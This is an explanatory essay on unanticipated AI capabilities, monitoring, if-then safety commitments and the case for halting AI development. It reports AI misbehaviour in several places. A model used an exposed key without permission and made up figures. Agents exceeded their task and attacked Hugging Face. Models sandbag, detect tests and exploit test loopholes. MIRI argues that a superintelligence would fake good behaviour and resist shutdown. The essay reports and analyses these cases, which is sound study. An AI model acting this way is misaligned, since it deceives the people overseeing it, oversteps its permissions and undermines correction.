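# Unanticipated AI capabilities and whether monitoring can give timely warning

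## What unanticipated capabilities are and what monitoring means

An unanticipated capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that its developers and outside forecasters did not predict, or that its developers did not find when they tested the model. Some well-known examples, such as arithmetic in early language models, are harmless. But a model that turned out to be able to break into well-protected computer networks, or to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, could do great damage before anyone had prepared for it.

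One broad answer to this problem is a monitoring strategy, under which development continues while companies, governments and researchers watch for signs of danger and act when they see them. The other is advance restraint, under which they halt or slow development before anyone has observed a danger. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

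### How a model gets its abilities

Programmers write conventional software line by line, so they can usually tell from the code what it should do. A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. There are billions or trillions of weights, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them during training by adjusting them whenever the network makes a mistake.

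Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network often practises predicting the next word. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on examples from one field, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent progress has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, although larger pretraining runs still help.

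Training a model does not require anyone to list the abilities it should have. A network that can add is better at predicting the next word of a worked sum, so training may produce the ability to add even though no one asked for it. Researchers also cannot simply read a model's abilities from its weights after training, because its information is spread across very many units and existing methods of interpreting it rely on large simplifications.

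Models of this kind are "grown, not built", in the words of the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1*, so people can learn what a model can do only by testing it or watching it in use. Tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, the testers know that it can lie, but if it never lies, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. The Centre likens testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

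AI models are usually part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions or copies of itself to work with. With a suitable scaffold, a model can serve as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, for instance by browsing the web, creating files and running programs.

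Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its safeguards are then easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall it.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is an early statement of the problem. It brings together observations that other researchers had made separately and argues that large models combine high predictability with high unpredictability.

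Developers can predict a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions fall from the real data. When they increase the size of the network, the training data and the computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources cuts it by about the same proportion. This pattern had held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could work out in advance roughly how much better a bigger model would be on average, and what it would cost.

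However, the loss is an average over all the data, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

They also tested an ability that nobody had set out to build. They gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm made for this purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers thought that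 machine learning should not be used for this task, but wanted to show that a general text predictor had learned to do it about as poorly as the specialised tool. Accuracy rose with model size, so the experiment is better evidence that abilities can go unnoticed than that they arrive suddenly.

Predictable average performance makes investing in larger models less risky, which speeds up development. Developers still have trouble foreseeing what their models will do once people use them, because particular abilities are hard to predict. Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep building and releasing such models anyway, and they proposed ways to guide the process, including shared computing infrastructure that would let more scientists study large models.

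### How an ability can come as a surprise

Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and it could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers disagree about whether better measurement would have revealed such jumps in advance.

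Other abilities come from what people add after a model is trained. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains because they do not depend on a better base model. A user may spend more computing power on each answer, build a better scaffold, or supply assets that the developer's testers never had, such as classified data. Researchers used a new way to spend extra computing power to make Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers try to anticipate such gains when they test a model. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that developers cannot anticipate all of them, since a scaffold costs little compared with pretraining and the method for building one spreads freely once known.

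An ability may also be present from the start but go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The players only typed text into the model, whereas in the Qwen result researchers changed how the model ran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do.

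How to monitor for an unanticipated capability depends on where it comes from. Studying smaller models might give warning of an ability that appears with scale, but it helps little with an ability that depends on a scaffold no one has invented yet. To find that kind, testers have to retest old models with new tools. Finding an ability that a model has had all along requires more varied testing, or attention to what users are doing.

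### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it is inclined to do in practice. The results of capability evaluations depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompting, tools or further training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not know how to bring it out. It may also mean that the model performed below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging.

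An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows the difference between a capability and a tendency. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed key, a code that gives a program access to a service. It used the key without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made some up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. Finding and using the key took a capability, but a test of skill alone would have missed the model's tendency to do so uninvited.

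For deliberate misuse, capability is the more basic concern, because the human user supplies the intention and may find a way around the model's tendency to refuse. For a model to cause harm on its own initiative, it must be both able and inclined to do so.

### What monitoring consists of

"Monitoring" refers to two activities. Engineers monitor a system by inspecting it while it runs, for example by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before answering. Companies, governments and researchers monitor the technology by tracking what new models can do and how fast that is changing.

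OpenAI's model Astra raised questions of both kinds when the company announced it in September 2026. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a dispute over "recurrent depth", a technique that Astra reportedly uses and that moves some of the model's reasoning into internal computations that produce no readable text. Safety researchers objected that this makes the model's behaviour harder to check. Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own classification, after it found two previously unknown security flaws during an internal test. The choice between a monitoring strategy and advance restraint depends on this sort of news about how far the technology has come.

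Warning can come from forecasts, tests before release, observation of use and incident reports. Forecasters extend past trends or reason from smaller models to larger ones. The trend they find depends on the measure they use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures shows no change. That measure comes from a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time warning of rapid gains as a gap in the field. It suggests that companies track signs of AI doing AI research, such as the share of code that AI writes and the number and length of the experiments that agents run.

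Tests before release include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers search a model for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Many developers link the results to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised in advance to act. A promise to take a stated protective step at that level is called an if-then commitment. Twelve companies published or updated documents containing such plans in 2025.

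Some developers set a warning threshold below the critical level for a capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, which provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The company treats reaching this threshold as a warning because the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This works as long as no capability grows by more than the gap between the two levels before the next round, but an unanticipated capability is the kind that might.

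After release, a developer can study how customers use a model and ban accounts that look suspicious, but only if it runs the model itself. It can see little of how open-weight models are used on other people's computers. Incident reports, such as the six that OpenAI published in September, record what has already gone wrong, so they help most when small failures come before large ones. When it published them, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

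Governments depend on what companies choose to tell them unless the law requires more. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with whistleblower protections and efforts to track progress in other countries. Without such measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Even with good reporting, the results would be hard to interpret, because nobody has a reliable way to turn a benchmark score into a level of risk.

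### When monitoring protects

A monitoring strategy protects people only if somebody detects the danger early enough and then acts on it.

Detection has become harder in some respects. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Tests can also make a model appear more able than it is, because models can sometimes get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts.

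A warning is early enough if the warning time, meaning the time between detecting a dangerous capability and the first serious harm it could do, is longer than the response takes. Response times vary greatly. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks while it built and tested stronger protections, whereas major legislation typically takes years. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a warning comes too late to recall them.

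A warning can arrive in time and still leave outsiders unsure whether the problem was fixed, as happened with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In six hours of work, its testers also found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model to the public, but the institute could not verify the final version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be sound, but objected that outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute.

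## The case for monitoring AI development instead of opposing it

Defenders of monitoring argue that nobody can write sensible restrictions for dangers that nobody has observed, and that people learn which dangers are real by building AI systems and watching them closely. Few of these defenders think that today's tests and reporting rules are good enough. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), described how Anthropic reasoned in 2023 and 2024. The company expected that AI might help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. It therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Once the risks were clearer, legislators could use that evidence to "precisely target the most concerning risks".

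People with very different expectations about AI share this preference. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes the most relaxed view. It argues that AI that could threaten humanity is a remote prospect, and that policymakers should deal with more urgent harms while research on alignment continues. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. They favour building society's capacity to absorb harm and recover (resilience) over limiting who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation).

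In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a Google DeepMind safety strategy for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and they count on progress being gradual enough to test safety methods along the way. Amodei thinks serious risks have already arrived, yet he opposes a halt.

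The Brookings version of the argument is out of date. Its author wrote in July 2025 that there was "plenty of time", because no evidence suggested that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a technician. Seven months later, Anthropic acknowledged in the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research. The other versions do not depend on danger being far away.

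### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

Amodei's main evidence against early rules comes from Anthropic's safety policy. He says a company that writes a rigid list of requirements for future models may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, and then find that the list omitted some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy much more easily than legislators can rewrite a law.

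Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation can lock in categories before anyone knows which ones matter. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance as high-risk, although insurers use it both to make decisions about people and to turn scanned forms into text. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions could discourage companies from trying forms of human oversight that lie in between.

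They also doubt that anyone can justify a restriction by estimating the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent) a "speculative" risk, meaning that more evidence could resolve the uncertainty about it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, so further measurement could settle whether the asteroid would hit. By contrast, more observation is unlikely to settle an estimate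 that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade. If catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, research can show whether the risk is real. A government that restricts AI before that research is done limits people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

However, the analogy is weaker than it looks. Measuring an asteroid does not bring it closer, but somebody has to build a more capable AI model before anyone can observe it. The astronomers also had seven years' warning.

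The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues applies here. Acting early and waiting both carry risks, so the dilemma alone does not favour either side. Amodei points to an older form of it, the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Defenders of monitoring respond to the evidence dilemma by trying to produce evidence faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge any AI policy partly by how much they will learn from it. Open-weight models have mixed value by this standard, because outsiders can study them but nobody can easily monitor how people use them. Shah and colleagues also describe an evidence dilemma but are more cautious. They argue that society cannot wait to see a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it, so they want to prepare safeguards before the evidence is clear, while development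 continues. They focus on dangers from capabilities they can already foresee and leave more speculative dangers to later research.

### The price of waiting

Slowing AI development could also delay cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short halt would lead to many preventable deaths.

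Restrictions can also take tools away from the people who protect others. Google has built language models into its fuzzing tools, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers made models useless for finding bugs, the people who maintain critical software would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

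A later essay by the same two authors, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), describes the United States government's attempt to control encryption. Officials restricted exports, proposed a guaranteed way for the government to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. As a counterexample, the essay notes that the public accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

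The argument from lost benefits is strongest against a long halt. It is weaker against a short delay, which Amodei himself now accepts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes his view that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed a year or two for alignment work.

### Learning from real systems

Real use exposes mistakes that look obvious afterwards. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which showed which patients had sepsis in the test data but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its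 developers had not expected people to chat for more than a few turns.

Developers make the same argument about alignment. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, applies the idea to safety practices. He thinks companies should put early versions of these practices into use and improve them with experience, as they do with products, because waiting for mature methods would take too long.

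All this assumes that today's models are a good guide to tomorrow's. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. If developers went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, the researchers think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

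Two parts of DeepMind's approach depend on this assumption. Researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and discover flawed assumptions as abilities improve. They can also plan for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale, instead of needing methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system.

The assumption concerns inputs, and Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume any limit on progress per month or year. They think AI could automate research, including AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and developers must double their inputs to take a model from a warning level to a dangerous one. The safeguard is ready in time if inputs double every year, but not if they double every three months, even though progress is equally continuous in both cases.

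Approximate continuity also covers only general capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues found that a model's average performance can improve smoothly while its performance on one task jumps. A model could suddenly get better at designing pathogens without contradicting anything Shah and colleagues assume, and that might be the only gain that mattered. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its misalignment analysis.

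### Slow adoption as a source of time

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason to expect that there will be time to respond. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and they believe most of AI's benefits and risks come from use. If so, a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause sudden harm.

Their view has some historical support. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could move to harder driving conditions only as quickly as safety allowed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

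Deploying AI slowly would also test it repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but they regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

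This argument has two large gaps. The more important one, which Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their 2026 essay, is that attackers can do damage with a new model without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A criminal can use a model on the day it comes out, even though a company may spend years fitting it into its work. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rely on the balance between attack and defence.

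Harm can also begin before release. In the summer of 2026, before any customer had adopted them, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task during an evaluation and carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reports that this incident helped persuade Amodei that development should slow.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Opponents of a halt often doubt that it would work. The techniques for building AI models are widely known, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan say nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI and think other countries can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license models, ban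 open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a society that has relied on such controls to keep AI out of the wrong hands may have little else to protect it if someone steals model weights or finds a cheaper way to train. They would rather strengthen defences that work whatever the source of an attack. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that governments have so far done little of this.

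Supporters of monitoring disagree about how much chip controls achieve. Amodei considers advanced chips a bottleneck and credits American export controls on them with much of the country's lead over China. He opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest measure that buys a few months at most, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. If a few months are enough to fix the most exposed systems, even an imperfect restriction has some value.

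The enforcement objection also applies to monitoring, because a developer that ignores a ban can also ignore a promise to test its models. Karnofsky makes this point about his own proposal in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), noting that partial enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. He suggests that early voluntary promises include an escape clause that releases a company if a competitor that made no such promise is close to building more capable models.

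### If-then commitments

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, presents if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect a dangerous ability soon can also expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive have to accept little more than the cost of testing. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

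The developer or regulator first sets the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, researchers would ideally give novices a laboratory and the model, and compare them with novices who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment with a real weapon. Researchers can instead set tasks that involve a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a messaging service, to learn where advice helps most. In the cheapest and most common tests, researchers only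 ask a model questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them probably cannot guide anyone through making one.

The trigger should go off before a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky calls the gap between the two a "buffer". It allows for tests that miss part of what a model can do and for the time it takes to build protections.

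Once the trigger is met, the developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting dangerous advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it must not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects that, in practice, a developer would have to pause further development when warning signs appeared.

By 2024, three companies had adopted versions of this scheme. OpenAI rated risks from "low" to "critical". Its rules allowed release of a model only if the risk with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" but decided on the matching safeguards case by case. GovAI, an AI governance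 research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that 11 companies have followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks.

### When nobody can rule a danger out

The wording of the trigger determines what happens when test results are unclear. Under one possible rule, a developer adds safeguards if tests show that a model is dangerous. Under another, it adds them unless tests show that the model is safely below the threshold. If the results are unclear, only the second rule requires safeguards, which shifts the burden of proof from the people who suspect a danger to the company that wants to release the model.

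Anthropic applied the more cautious rule in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had to use stronger safeguards if a model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical education, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below that threshold.

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was clearly better at some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved in qualitatively different ways from any model they had tried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not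 established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections but "could not rule out the need" for them. It added that testing takes longer as a model gets closer to a threshold. The company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards while it continued testing, and kept the option of removing them.

Separate language models checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that stored the weights. Because the weights are a large file, this limit would give staff more time to notice a thief copying them.

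The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, but customers could still use the model. The same rule would be far more demanding at a level for which nobody has adequate safeguards, because a company that could not rule out the danger would have to stop. The if-then commitment would then be close to advance restraint.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February, it explained that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest protections alone. It cited research from RAND, a policy institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets public safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments,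 and it requires a risk report every three to six months.

Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some of the pressure now comes from law, since California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to publish such frameworks.

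### Foresight, testing and time

Monitoring does not require anyone to predict exactly when an ability will appear, but somebody must think of the ability to test for it. Karnofsky accepts that risks nobody has yet imagined may matter more than those on today's lists, but he replies that some safeguards, such as protecting the weights, help against many dangers. Protecting the weights does guard against theft, but it does nothing about an unlisted ability in a model that the public can already use.

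Tests must also detect the abilities a model has. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, since better prompts, tools or further training may bring it out later. Anthropic's experience suggests the practical problems are considerable. When the company reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. The original policy had called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted it had no way to predict such a margin confidently. It judged the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly.

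By 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company could still respond to its own uncertainty by adding safeguards, but it had much more difficulty using that uncertainty to persuade other companies and governments to act.

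Amodei has worried most about the assumption that there will be enough time. In his September essay, he argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also proposed laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

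## The case for restraint before danger is visible

Supporters of advance restraint doubt that a warning will come early enough, or be clear enough, for people to act on it. Some want to halt work on the most powerful AI systems. Others want to slow development so that testing and safeguards can keep up. Since 2026, this second group has included the heads of several leading AI companies.

### Why there may be no alarm

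Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that spent two decades studying how to make advanced AI safe and now campaigns against building it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with an experiment reported in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors pretending to be calm responded only 10% of the time.

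Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is a more reliable sign of fire than an alarm, but an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He expects impressive results, the equivalent of smoke, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

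Even the people developing a technology have failed to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks outsiders do even worse, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them with their current tools. In 2017, he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

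He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading on which a recent result had been between 50% and 60%. Within a few months, researchers had built a system that scored about 70%.

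Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked almost the same question about every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The gap casts less doubt on the forecasts than it seems to because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, the first group had already answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs and may have given a late date for the last question to stay consistent.

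Milestones do not settle how close AGI is either, because a success may only show that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without broader intelligence. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. Models now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

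Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" is more about getting people to agree that it is time to act than about detecting danger. Testers could find a dangerous ability and still fail to persuade anyone to act. Yudkowsky doubted that a stronger signal would help much, since institutions that ignore a serious danger thirty years away will probably not respond competently when it is five years away. He did not call for a halt to AI development at the time, but he wanted researchers to start work on alignment at once.

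Another reader suggested that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and that a society could likewise choose a signal in advance and practise responding to it. If-then commitments are an attempt at this, but Anthropic's ambiguous biology results show how hard it is to define a signal so that everyone agrees when it has occurred.

### The argument for a halt

MIRI's *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues for stopping the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

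The argument's premises are that some dangerous abilities will appear without warning and that the first serious failure may be irreversible. If both are true, policymakers who wait for evidence of danger will act too late, because the first evidence may be a disaster that can't be undone.

MIRI supports the first premise by pointing out that AI has sometimes spent very little time at human level. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Early signs of danger are also easy to dismiss. The first models that tried to deceive their testers did it badly, and some observers concluded that the behaviour was harmless. If developers train a model to stop showing dangerous reasoning, they may only teach it to hide that reasoning.

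For the second premise, MIRI uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about its opponent but works around any obstacle to winning. MIRI expects ASI to pursue its goals in the same way, because long and difficult projects require persistence despite obstacles. If developers had given an ASI the wrong goals, their attempts to correct it or switch it off would be obstacles too, so its best strategy would be to behave well until nobody could stop it.

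MIRI does not think behavioural tests could expose such a system. Watching how someone uses power in a board game does not show whether they would abuse real power, and no tester can safely give an ASI a real chance to take over. Engineers usually improve a technology by fixing it after it fails, but here they would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered.

The case for restraint depends mainly on the premise that a failure could be irreversible. Both camps accept that some abilities come as a surprise. People tolerate surprises from medicines and software because they can withdraw the product and repair much of the damage. They could not do so after an irreversible failure, which need not involve superintelligence. For example, nobody could recall a pathogen once it had spread, or the published weights of a model that had helped to make it.

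Even so, people could learn in time if smaller failures of the same kind came first. MIRI argues that many alignment problems do not appear in weaker systems. The misbehavior of OpenAI's agents in 2026 is partial evidence against this, because it was serious and came when the agents could do only limited damage. MIRI could reply that people noticed this misbehavior, and that failures people notice give little evidence about a system that is good at concealment. Tests of today's models cannot settle whether that reply is right.

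### What a halt would involve

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing ASI until scientists agree that people can build it without destroying themselves. It thinks reaching that agreement could take several generations of researchers, and that a ban by only the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

Its most urgent proposal is an "off switch". Governments would find out who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites, and decide beforehand who can order a shutdown and how. They could use the same arrangements in a smaller emergency, such as AI systems getting stuck in loops with each other and slowing down the internet.

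MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that the aim of building an off switch is to be able to make agreements to stop, check that others are keeping them, and enforce them (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said building one would not mean shutting down all AI development, and admitted that the world has neither an off switch nor the political will to use one. The idea also appeals to some people who have doubts about a long halt, as in Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (2025).

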